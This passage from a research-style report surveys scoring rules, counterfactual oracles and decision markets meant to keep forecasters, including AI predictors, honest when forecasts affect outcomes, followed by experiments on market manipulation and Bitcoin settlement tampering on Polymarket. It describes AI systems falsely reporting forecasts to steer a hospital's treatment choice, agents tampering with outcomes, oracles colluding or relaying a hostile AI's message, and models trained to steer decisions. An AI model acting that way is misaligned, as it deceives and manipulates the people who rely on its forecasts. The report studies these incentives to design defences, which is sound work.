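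Developers can avoid rewarding this if each training step treats the outcome as fixed. In the software example, an AI that starts at 50% sees the project succeed 74% of the time and moves its report to 74%. The true probability is then 78.8%, and after a few more rounds the report settles at 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such training methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. They also find that prediction markets end close to fixed points if each trader has little weight. In the bank example, the result depends on where the AI starts. An AI that starts at 50% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but one of them causes a bank run.

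### Audits and flat pay

Another approach is to punish misreporting directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast. When the original probability is 80% and the drift is 0.2, this model is the same as the software example.

Suppose an auditor catches a misreport with a probability equal to the squared gap between the report and 80%, so a 10-point exaggeration has a 1% chance of being caught. By Chan's formula, adding a $540 fine to the $100 quadratic rule lowers the best report from 90% to 81%. A larger fine brings the best report closer to 80%, but Chan proves that no finite fine makes complete honesty optimal under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

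He then drops the score. If the forecaster receives a flat payment and faces the same audits, she does best to report exactly 80%, because the fine is the only part of her income that her report affects. Flat pay amounts to setting s to zero while keeping the fine for misreporting. It also removes the reward for research, so the analyst who had to spend $500 to improve his estimate would save the money and report what he already believed, unless the audits also punished ignorance.

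Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose a fine on an algorithm. His audits also compare the report with the original probability, which someone must know, and a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Even a perfect audit could enforce an inaccurate forecast. In his second model, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the original probability is 80%, a report of 80% lowers it to 69.2%, so the forecaster passes the audit with a forecast that is nearly 11 points too high.

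### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid the problem by separating the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward. In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, from everyone. After the outcome occurs, an automatic system rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle receives no reward. The oracle therefore gets the highest expected reward by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which is why they call it a counterfactual oracle.

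They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, a company earned its baseline profit. When people did see it, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a baseline of 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a public prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would be correct. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the public ones, where it kept predicting the baseline. The method removes the reward for influencing people, but it produces forecasts of what would happen if nobody saw them, which can be wrong once people do.

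Scoring answers only rarely also reduces the expected penalty for misreporting. Under the $100 quadratic rule, reporting 80% when the true probability is 20% costs an average of $36. If the system scores only 1% of answers, the expected cost is 36 cents. An oracle with no outside incentive still does best to be honest, since multiplying its expected score by 0.01 doesn't change which report earns the most. But if the oracle gains $500 whenever people read the higher number, the sponsor has to raise the maximum reward from $100 to about $137,500 to deter the lie.

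The average stake is then reasonable, but the stake in a scored episode is enormous. If the oracle, or anyone who shares its reward, can affect the event or the automatic checker and finds out that an answer is hidden, the full $137,500 rule applies. Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee assumes that nobody can manipulate the checker. Training is also slower because the oracle learns only from hidden answers.

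The choice of questions is limited too. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the answer is hidden, someone must still try the treatment so that there is an outcome to score. Nobody may then put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

Influence can also come from other AI systems. In a 2019 post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles. One entrant suggested asking an oracle to predict the message that people would send back to themselves a week later if they had not seen its answer. The same entrant noticed that if a hostile AI took control during that week, it could write the message, and the oracle would deliver it to people in the present. As a partial remedy, commenters proposed that people stop using oracles for a while after each hidden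 answer, so that such messages could not pass from one oracle to the next.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider letting people read every answer but restricting the oracle to a short list of safe ones. This limits what one oracle can do, but two oracles might collude. If each supplies half of a longer answer and nobody can check the halves separately, they could together spell out a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next.

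*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle whose answers never actually have to be hidden. It chooses each answer using an internal model of the world in which nobody reads what it writes. This avoids the problem of rare, oversized rewards, but makes the forecast's accuracy depend on how accurate that model is.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

If people react to a forecast by choosing between known actions, the AI can predict what would happen under each action. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, an epidemic forecast leads to social distancing whenever it puts the chance of a surge above 50%, and distancing always prevents the surge. Every single-number forecast is therefore wrong, but an AI can correctly predict that cases will surge without distancing and will not surge with it, whatever officials decide.

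Boeken and colleagues show that this works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. A forecast that also frightened people into staying at home would fail this condition, because it would change the infection rate under either policy. The coding agent from the first section fails it too.

Even when the condition holds, an ordinary score gives the AI a reason to influence the choice of action. In an example from Hudson, certain hospital patients have a 90% chance of dying with normal care and a 20% chance with extra care. An honest AI reports both numbers, and the hospital chooses extra care. Under the $100 quadratic rule, the AI then earns $84 on average. If it falsely reports that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital chooses normal care. The AI then earns an average of $91 for its accurate 90% forecast, because deaths at a 90% rate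 are easier to predict than deaths at a 20% rate, and nobody tests the false forecast. A larger reward would increase the $7 gain from lying.

The size of the reward matters in Boeken and colleagues' solution. They reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out and add a smaller reward for accuracy. To guarantee honesty about the chosen action, the accuracy reward must be no larger than the smallest difference in expected value between any two actions.

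Suppose the hospital pays the AI $100 for each patient who survives. Extra care raises this payment by $70 on average, so an accuracy reward of up to $70 is safe under any proper scoring rule that pays between zero and that amount. With the quadratic rule and these probabilities, the AI would gain by lying only if the accuracy reward exceeded $1,000. But if extra care saved only one more patient in a hundred, the limit that is safe under any such rule would fall to $1. To raise this limit, the hospital would also have to raise the payment for each survivor.

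The hospital also has to put a value on every outcome that matters. Hudson argues that people often find this difficult, and that an outcome may change what they value or their ability to report it. An AI rewarded based on patient ratings, for instance, might prefer the treatment that makes patients easiest to please.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution removes the reward for making events predictable. It charges the AI for an estimate of the squared gap between its forecast and the true probability. A single outcome is not enough to make that estimate, but two independent cases under the same forecast are. If their outcomes are y₁ and y₂, each counted as 1 or 0, the charge is proportional to

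(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

which averages (f(p) − p)². In the software example, the AI now does best to report 80%. For the bank, it is indifferent between reporting 10% and 90%, since both are fixed points.

This method suits an AI that makes the same kind of forecast many times, so a company that will release its product only once can't use it. An AI that is unsure of the true probability could still lower its expected charge by forcing the outcome it predicted, and its incentive to do so grows with the size of the charge.

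### Acting at random and scaling up the payments

Hanson proposed running a separate market for each possible action and cancelling the trades on the actions not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, explain how this can mislead a manager who is deciding which of two developers to hire. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes that A's chance is 70% and that the market is right about B. She can profit only by correcting the market's estimate for A, and only if the manager hires A. She therefore pushes the estimate for B below 70% so that the manager hires A, the worse developer.

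Chen, Kash and colleagues remove this incentive by having the manager choose at random, with a known, positive probability for each developer. The market divides every payment by the probability of the developer he hires. In a logarithmic market with b = $100, correcting A's price is worth $2.16 on average if the manager hires A. If he hires A only 5% of the time, the market pays 20 times as much when he does, so the expert still expects $2.16 and no longer gains by influencing his choice.

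They prove that every action needs some chance of selection for strict honesty to be optimal in such a market. The manager can make the worse choice very unlikely, but the less likely he makes it, the more he could lose. With A's market opening at even odds, he could lose up to $1,386 if he chose A with 5% probability, and up to $69,315 if he chose it with 0.1% probability.

The larger payments also bring back outcome tampering. If the manager gives A a 5% chance of being hired and then hires A, traders' positions become worth 20 times as much as before. In the worked market, a tester who could force a delay for $5,000 was tempted if b was above $7,213. Here that threshold applies to b divided by the probability of the action, so with b = $100 the manager would have to give A at least a 1.4% chance to avoid tempting that tester. Giving the wrong developer a very small chance makes the manager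 unlikely to hire them, but it can give someone a reason to make them fail if they are hired.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show in *Securities Based Decision Markets* how to run the system with ordinary shares. If the manager hires A with probability 5%, a winning share in A's market pays $20. Traders pay for their shares in advance, which ensures that they can cover their losses, but they lose the money if he hires B. An expert on an unlikely action will therefore usually lose what she paid. Traders' average profit is the same as under the scoring version, but individual gains and losses can differ.

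Hudson doubts that people would keep a promise to take a sufficiently bad action at random, or that they would know the exact probabilities. Training would also require enormous amounts of data if some actions were very rare. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) avoids randomness by asking a single expert to recommend an action. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead scores forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences, so the expert's score doesn't depend on the decision. This requires a good proxy for every action, including those nobody takes.

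Chen, Kash and colleagues' markets also leave out experts who care which action the manager chooses. If developer A would pay the expert $1,000 for getting him hired, she would weigh that against her expected trading loss, as the project manager did. Craig Boutilier studied such experts and proposed adding a compensation payment, so that the payment and the expert's interest together work like an ordinary scoring rule. This requires the sponsor to know a lot about what the expert wants.

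### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's own solution lets the decision maker always take the best action. Two or more AIs predict the result of each action. Each AI's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If the hospital chooses the treatment whose results are easier to predict, both AIs' scores rise by the same amount and their rewards don't change.

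Suppose one AI claims that extra care leads to a 95% risk of death, while the other honestly reports 20%. The hospital judges each treatment by the most favourable forecast it receives, so it still chooses extra care. Under the $100 quadratic rule, the liar loses $56.25 on average and the honest AI gains the same amount. If both told the same lie, either could gain $56.25 on average by switching to the truth. If one AI understated the risk of normal care enough to make it look better than extra care, the hospital would try it and the other AI would profit from the error.

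Hudson proves that, when all the AIs know the true probabilities, the hospital takes the best action in every equilibrium and the AIs are honest about that action, though not necessarily exactly honest about the others. The hospital can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random, and unlike in Chen, Kash and colleagues' markets, it can leave out any action it would find unacceptable. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule, which treats all actions, outcomes and AIs alike, can achieve the basic result only if it is zero-sum. With a symmetric rule, the sponsor doesn't have to put a value on each outcome.

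The size of the reward cancels out of this result too, but zero-sum scoring also changes the incentive to tamper. If two AIs both predict 80%, each receives nothing whether the project is on time or late, so neither gains from changing the outcome. If one predicts 80% and the other 70%, the first receives $5 if the project is on time and loses $15 if it is late, so it has a $20 stake in the outcome, compared with $60 if it made the same forecast alone. A coding agent that disagrees with its rival could still profit by changing the release date, and that profit would grow in proportion to the size of the reward.

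Collusion is a more serious problem if the AIs share an outside interest. If both would gain from the hospital choosing normal care, they can tell the same lie about extra care. Their scores then cancel, so neither loses any reward by lying, however large the reward is. A larger reward gives each AI more reason to break the agreement, but this may not help if the two are copies of one model that reason alike.

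Hudson tested the idea in an earlier version of the work, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), using a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately trained models with rewards for influencing the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, they became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision maker towards, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. When the scoring compared two different predictions from the same model, it reduced steering faster than simply removing the reward for it.

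Hudson notes that the theory assumes all the AIs have the same information, although the experiments included some disagreement between predictions. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a professor asks two AIs which restaurant to go to for lunch, their forecasts can still affect which dish he orders.

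## Experiments with human traders

Economists have tested some of these ideas by paying volunteers, usually students, to trade in laboratory markets. The experimenters decide what each share is worth, give each trader part of the information, and pay some traders extra for distorting the price. They can therefore calculate what the price would be if everyone traded honestly, which the sponsor of a real market can't do.

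In most of these markets, traders post offers to buy or sell, and a trade happens when somebody accepts one. The stakes depend on how much money traders have and on how the manipulators' outside payment compares with what they could lose by trading. There is no b to adjust because there is no automated market maker.

### Manipulators who pay for their own losses

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) used a share that could pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so their combined information was enough to determine its value. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, but they failed to distort prices. Hanson, Oprea and Porter concluded that the other traders allowed for the bonus because they knew which way the manipulators wanted to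 push the price. Traders do the same in Hanson and Oprea's model when they know a manipulator's average target.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) point out in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that these manipulators also had a reason to hold back. Each bore the losses on their own trades, but a higher price raised every manipulator's bonus, so each would have preferred the others to push it up.

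Oprea and colleagues (2007), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, added observers who did not trade but earned money for correctly guessing whether a share was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators kept their trading profits and losses and also earned a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed a target value. The manipulators tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

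Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) replaced the human manipulator with a program that bought early and sold late, whether or not this was profitable. The program raised average prices when the share's value was low and some traders knew it, but had no significant effect on the last price of a trading period. The program made money on average, while the human traders lost money.

### A manipulator with a third of the money

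Deck and colleagues deliberately made manipulation easier. Eight traders started each three-minute period with 300 units of experimental money, worth $1.50. Each received a clue, correct two times out of three, about whether a share was worth 100 or 0. In most periods of one session, a manipulator who knew the share's true value joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the cash in the market.

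The manipulator earned money only if forecasters who were watching the market bet on the wrong value. He received $6.25 if they put, on average, half of their budget on that value, and $12.50 if they put all of it there. His trading profits and losses did not affect his pay. The forecasters' payments followed a proper scoring rule.

Deck and colleagues calculated how closely prices and bets correlated with the best possible estimate from all eight clues. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

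| Session | Correlation of prices with the best estimate | Correlation of forecasters' bets with the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulators, traders have 50% more cash | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulators in 16 of 20 periods | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08, depending on the forecasters' experience |

Inexperienced forecasters did worse than chance in the session with manipulators because they tended to bet on the wrong value. The extra cash can't explain the damage, since prices remained informative when Deck and colleagues gave ordinary traders the same total amount.

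The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their periods, while the other traders lost 9% of their starting money on average. The manipulators could profit because prices were often wrong to begin with. Suppose a share is worth 0 but trades at 65. A manipulator who sells at 65 makes a large profit, and if his sales bring the price down only to 55, forecasters will still bet on the wrong value. He gives up the profit he could have made by selling further. In models of market scoring rules, the loss of such profit deters lying, but in this experiment the profit was worth nothing to the manipulators. A sponsor who looked for manipulators among the traders who lost money would have missed most of them.

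The forecasters could still have learned something from the balance between unaccepted offers to buy and to sell, because the manipulators posted only 22% of offers, although they took part in 57% of trades. The most successful forecasters followed that balance and largely ignored prices. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator would exploit this by posting misleading offers.

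Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so each row of the table depends on a single group of traders. Even without a manipulator, the markets were not very accurate. The average price was 61 when the share was worth 0 and 71 when it was worth 100. Their experiment shows that a rich manipulator who ignores losses can ruin a mediocre market, but not how large the losses must be to stop a manipulator who wants to avoid them.

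### When managers stop trusting the price

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) starts with a market that works very well without manipulators. It has eight traders, four managers and three possible states of the world. Each state has a share that pays 10 units if that state is true. Half of the traders learn that one of the two false states is false, and the other half learn that the other one is.

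The managers see the prices of all trades and vote on what to do. A policy that fits the true state pays each manager 400 units, one that doesn't costs each of them 400, and keeping the status quo pays each of them 100. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of being right.

In some periods, two of the traders are manipulators. Each receives 1,000 units if the managers adopt the policy for a state the manipulators know is false, but loses 400 if the managers adopt either of the other two policies. So getting the managers to choose the manipulators' policy instead of the right one is worth 1,400 units to each manipulator, and confusing them into keeping the status quo is worth 500. A trader who does nothing ends the period with 250 units from the market, which is also the most he can lose by trading.

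Suppose the possible states are "early", "on time" and "late", and the true state is "on time". The manipulators and two honest traders know that "early" is false, and the other four traders know that "late" is false. The manipulators bid up the price of "early" until it is close to the price of "on time". The two honest traders who know that "early" is false still work out the truth, but the other four can't tell which of the two high-priced states is true. In Choo and colleagues' theoretical analysis, manipulators can hide the true state this way, but they can't push the price of a false state above the price of the true one.

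The experiment had 14 sessions. In half of them, everyone knew whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and honest traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

| Situation | Highest price was on the true state | Managers adopted the right policy | Managers adopted the manipulators' policy | Managers kept the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
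| No manipulators, and everyone knows it | 93% | 93% | 2% | 2% |
| No manipulators, but people suspect them | 95% | 76% | 5% | 14% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knows it | 75% | 59% | 21% | 14% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspect them | 68% | 43% | 20% | 34% |

Suspicion of manipulation greatly reduced managers' earnings even when there were no manipulators. When managers thought there might be manipulators but there were none, always voting for the policy with the highest price would have earned a manager 374 units on average. Their actual votes were worth 237, which is 37% less. A sponsor whose stake is large enough to deter every manipulator may therefore still get little benefit from the market if decision makers don't know that it is.

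When manipulators were present, following the highest price would still have earned the managers roughly 140 to 200 units. Their votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market, because many managers voted against the market. In 28 of these markets, the highest price was at least four times the second-highest, and in 25 of those 28 the state with the highest price was the true one. So the managers could have relied on the price when one state was far ahead and kept the status quo otherwise.

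Deception also cost the manipulators little. A manipulator who did nothing would have ended with 250 units if the managers had then chosen the right policy. The manipulators averaged 605 units when everyone knew about them and 667 when people only suspected them. Given how often the managers adopted each policy, Choo and colleagues' figures imply that a manipulator gave up only about 16 to 27 units by trading and gained about 370 to 440 from the managers' decisions.

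### Why the results differ

| | Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Deck and colleagues | Choo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside payment | Rises with the median price | Up to $12.50 a period, when an ordinary trader starts with $1.50 | Up to 1,400 units, with 250 at risk in the market |
| Trading losses | Manipulators bear them | Don't affect manipulators' pay | Manipulators bear them |
| Direction of the push | Always up | Towards whichever value is false | Towards one of two false states |
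| Effect on prices | None found | Almost all information lost | True state has the highest price in 68–75% of markets, instead of 93–95% |

Manipulators who bear their own losses aren't stopped by them if the losses are small compared with the outside payment, as models of price manipulation predict and Choo and colleagues' markets show. The direction in which manipulators push the price probably matters too, since traders can correct for a bias they know about. But the manipulators in Oprea and colleagues' experiment had a target that revealed nothing about the share's value, and they still failed.

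These experiments differ from one another in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference caused their results to differ. Nobody raised the outside payment in steps until manipulation began while keeping the rest of the design fixed, which would have shown directly how large a stake needs to be for a given outside incentive. Choo and colleagues did test one feature by itself, whether everyone knew that manipulators were present, and found that this knowledge helped the honest traders only a little.

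### Random bets in real markets

Other researchers have placed bets in existing markets and watched how people responded. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election and found that prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

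Rasooly and Rozzi used 817 markets on Manifold, so they could detect much slower changes. Their bets moved prices up 5 points in one group of markets and down 5 points in the other, opening a 10-point gap between the groups. A full correction would have closed that gap.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
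| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Rasooly and Rozzi spent less than $2 to move a typical price by nearly 3 points for two months. They left out any market in which a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, or $2 at the rate for charitable donations.

Their simulations suggest one reason for the slow recovery. In the basic version, 11 traders with different opinions have 100 units of money each. Under the pricing formula used, moving the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 units, slightly more than any one trader has. The traders are also cautious about risk, and they bring the price only about 40% of the way back. With more traders, more money is available to correct the price, and it recovers further. If the traders adopt the market price as their own belief, it never recovers.

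The field results mostly followed the same pattern. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, more trading, or a matching question on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gave traders another probability to compare with the price.

| Feature of the market | Share of the gap closed after a week, with more of it | With less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |
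| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), only 37% of the price gap had closed after a week.

### Play money and real money

Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at nearly one to one, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. This time they moved prices by 4 points instead of 5, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. Judging by average trading volume before their bets, these markets had about nine times as much money at stake as the earlier ones.

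The gap between the two groups again narrowed but did not close completely. It seemed to narrow faster in the cash markets than in the full set of play-money markets, but the cash markets were also busier. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, the gap narrowed by about 43% in the cash markets and 51% in the play-money ones. Higher stakes therefore had no clear effect on how well traders corrected the price.

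This is only a rough test of the effect of stakes. Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign markets to a currency at random, and the two experiments took place about a year apart. The sample was small, and Manifold closed most of the cash markets before some had a full week of data. The experimenters manipulated the prices themselves and ignored their losses, so the results can't show whether higher stakes would deter someone from manipulating a price.

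Rasooly and Rozzi expect a shift of the same size to last longer in very large markets, partly because traders need more money to reverse it. An expensive bet might also seem to come from a well-informed trader. If they are right, a sponsor who raises b can rely less on other traders to reverse manipulation that the cost did not deter.

The most effective size for a manipulator's shift is also unknown. Rasooly and Rozzi used one size within each experiment, and they suspect that medium-sized shifts have the greatest lasting effect because very large ones would not look credible. The size matters to a sponsor because small shifts are the hardest to deter by raising b. Rasooly and Rozzi also note that a manipulator who bet repeatedly in one market might do better than they did with a single bet.

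### Students who bet on their own ratings

None of the traders in these experiments could change the outcome, but Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2013), in *Instructor Rating Markets*, studied traders who could. In 2010, they ran markets on ten classes at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, over five periods of about two weeks. Anyone at the institute could trade. At the end of each period, the students in a class rated their instructor, and each share paid the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100.

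Some classes had only three to five raters. With five raters, a student who changed her rating from 100 to 0 lowered the payout by 20 points per share. If she had bet against 100 shares, she would gain 2,000 units of virtual money, with no penalty for the false rating. In Chakraborty and Das's voting game, traders in this position usually collude.

Chakraborty and colleagues found little sign that students manipulated ratings to profit from their trades. The researchers looked for students who gave the same rating in a class and each made at least 1,000 units by trading its shares. The clearest case involved three students who bet against an instructor, gave low ratings and made about 9,000 units between them. They controlled 20% of the rating, which was the lowest that the class ever gave. Some pairs of students made smaller profits, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they had manipulated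 the ratings on purpose.

The prices also predicted the next rating better than the previous rating did, and most of the new information came from students in the class. For seven classes, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the market ratings with the university's official evaluations, which had no connection to the trading, and found a correlation of 0.86.

That comparison would miss some kinds of tampering. Every trader started each period with 50 or 100 shares in every class, so students who kept their shares gained if their own instructor got a high rating. If they had all rated their instructors a little too generously, the instructors' ranking would have stayed the same and the correlation could still have been high. The search for matching ratings would also miss anyone who tampered alone, although Chakraborty and colleagues found no suspicious trading by individual raters who made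 large profits.

The students also had little to gain. The top prizes in the two prize draws were $69 and $150, and a trader's chances depended mainly on rank. The three suspected colluders made about 3,000 units each, only 6% of a trader's starting cash. Many raters didn't trade at all. By the last period, the ten classes had at least 70 raters but only 33 active traders. In Chakraborty and Das's game, traders are less likely to collude when they can't count on a partner to trade.

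Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that some students may not have noticed the opportunity to tamper, or may have cared more about giving honest feedback than about winning. McCarthy thought incentive theory overlooks motives of this kind. The markets suggest that people often won't tamper for a small chance of a modest prize, even when tampering is easy. The prizes were never large, so we can't tell from these markets how much money it would take to change that.

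### Experiments that change the subsidy

Few experiments have varied b directly. *The Effects of Prediction Market Design and Price Elasticity on Trading Performance* (Blohm, Riedl and colleagues, 2012) compared three values of b in a logarithmic market maker. For three weeks, 323 students and research assistants traded on 24 suggestions for improving business software, either in one market that covered all the suggestions or in a separate market for each. A share paid out if a panel of experts had ranked the suggestion among the five best.

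The table gives the correlation between each market's ranking of the suggestions and the experts' ranking.

| b | One market for all suggestions | A separate market for each |
|---|---|---|
| 219 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 548 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 877 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Only the correlation of 0.33 was statistically significant. Changing b had no overall effect on how well people traded. With separate markets, they did best at the middle value of b, which fits Berg and Proebsting's warning about prices that jump around or barely move. But each cell of the table comes from a single group of traders, so chance differences between groups could explain much of the pattern.

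A more basic limitation is that Blohm and colleagues did not vary the real reward. Students received course credit, and the best traders could win one of two MP3 players. Multiplying the liquidity parameter b by four changed how far each trade moved the price, but the prizes stayed the same. The experiment also had no manipulators, and traders could not influence the experts.

Other laboratory studies show that a sponsor can make a forecast better or worse without changing b. In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) found that market scoring rules gave more accurate forecasts when people traded in a fixed order than when they could trade at any time. It made no significant difference whether people reported probabilities or bought shares. In *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2023) found that the market maker's opening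 price can affect how much of the traders' information the market reveals.

*Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) also compared different kinds of automated market maker in short trading games with small groups of students. The instructor-rating markets provided a longer comparison between a logarithmic market maker with b = 125 and one that adjusts its own estimate of the share's value after each trade. The adjusting market maker's prices were steadier and, on average, closer to the final rating. However, its largest loss in any market was 13,763 units, compared with 5,299 for the logarithmic one, and its losses had no guaranteed limit. A sponsor who chose it for steadier prices would give up the cap on how much a tamperer could win from the market maker.

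There is little direct evidence about b, and the finding that busier markets are harder to manipulate doesn't show that raising b would have the same effect. A market may be busy because its question is popular, which brings more traders and more public information, and a sponsor can't produce either just by raising b. Rasooly and Rozzi give a similar warning, because they could not assign traders or volume to markets at random. Raising b can also increase trading volume when nobody has learned anything new, because the same price change takes more money. Manipulators add to the volume as well. In the markets of Deck and colleagues, periods with a manipulator had about 26 trades, compared with about 16 in periods without one, and the prices in the busier periods were worse.

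## Observation of real markets: settlement, sabotage and betting limits

The students who rated their instructors could change the result of a bet but had little to gain by doing so. In 2026, some traders on Polymarket, a large betting site whose trades appear on a public blockchain, could change a result and gain real money from it. The site offered a new bet on the price of Bitcoin every five minutes. Dai and colleagues' study of these bets gives unusually detailed evidence about how outcome tampering varies with its rewards and costs.

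### How a Bitcoin trade can settle a bet

An "up" share paid $1 if Bitcoin ended the five minutes at or above its starting price, and a "down" share paid $1 if it ended lower. Traders bought and sold these shares by posting offers to each other, so the market had no liquidity parameter b. Polymarket settled the bet using one reading of the price from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges.

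Someone who owned "up" shares could buy a large amount of Bitcoin in the last few seconds and lift its price above the starting level. She would probably lose money on the Bitcoin, because her own order would raise the price she paid and the price would fall back before she could sell. But if she owned enough "up" shares, the bet would pay her more than she lost. She could buy all the Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange, because traders who profit from price gaps keep prices on the other exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of Binance's.

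In the median five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar shares on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Although the Bitcoin market was thirty times larger than the bet, a tamperer only had to move the price at the end of the period. She seldom had to move it far, because Bitcoin's price changed by just 0.066% in the median period.

In Dai and colleagues' model of this strategy, Bitcoin dealers adjust their prices less in response to any late order if they expect some late orders to come from tamperers. If a tamperer pushed the price every time, each push would move it less, so she does best by pushing only some of the time. As in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, tampering is less profitable when others expect it, but it is still profitable.

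### What changed in the last ten seconds

Polymarket launched the five-minute bet on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading over the next eight weeks with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any of its short Bitcoin bets. They measured order flow, the difference in value between buy and sell orders, in each ten-second interval. After the launch, order flow in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period.

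About a tenth of the final price change disappeared within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. If news had caused these late orders, the price changes should have lasted. The pattern was strongest in the about 6% of periods when the two sides of the bet were nearly even ten seconds before the end. In those periods, the late jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large as in other periods, and about a quarter of the price change disappeared.

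To find the periods most likely to involve tampering, Dai and colleagues compared each period's order flow in the last ten seconds with its typical flow earlier on. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 periods, as manipulated. Order flow in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million in these periods and $68,000 in the others. The table shows how often the less likely side won when the late orders favoured it.

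| Price of the favourite ten seconds before the end | Underdog's wins when large late orders favoured it | Underdog's wins in normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

The near-even periods are better evidence of motive than the last row. Dai and colleagues' measure of late orders uses no information from Polymarket, yet it flagged 33% of near-even periods and only 9% of the rest. In the last row, a nearly certain bet lost about a third of the time, but this shows only that large orders can overturn a bet, and a trader who knew nothing about Polymarket could have placed them. When the favourite cost 90 cents or more, large late orders went for and against it about equally often, as unrelated orders would.

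### Profit, luck and hedging

Because Polymarket's trades are public, Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each wallet, the blockchain's equivalent of an account. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in total during them. 821 of about 243,000 wallets met both criteria. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and only about $90,000 in all the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

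This method guarantees that the "manipulators" made money. It also makes their poor results elsewhere weaker evidence than they seem, because people chosen for good luck in one set of games will have ordinary luck in the rest. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet could qualify through luck or unrelated information. A later check suggests that these explain only part of the profit. After Polymarket changed its settlement rule, Dai and colleagues applied the same profit test to a new set of periods with large orders, and only 184 wallets qualified, with $1.1 million between them.

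The Binance data do not identify traders, so Dai and colleagues could not match any wallet to a late Bitcoin order. The $8.2 million excludes fees and any losses on Bitcoin. It averages about $5,100 per manipulated period. The group would therefore have broken even if it had placed all $1.7 million of the late orders in each period and lost 0.3% on them.

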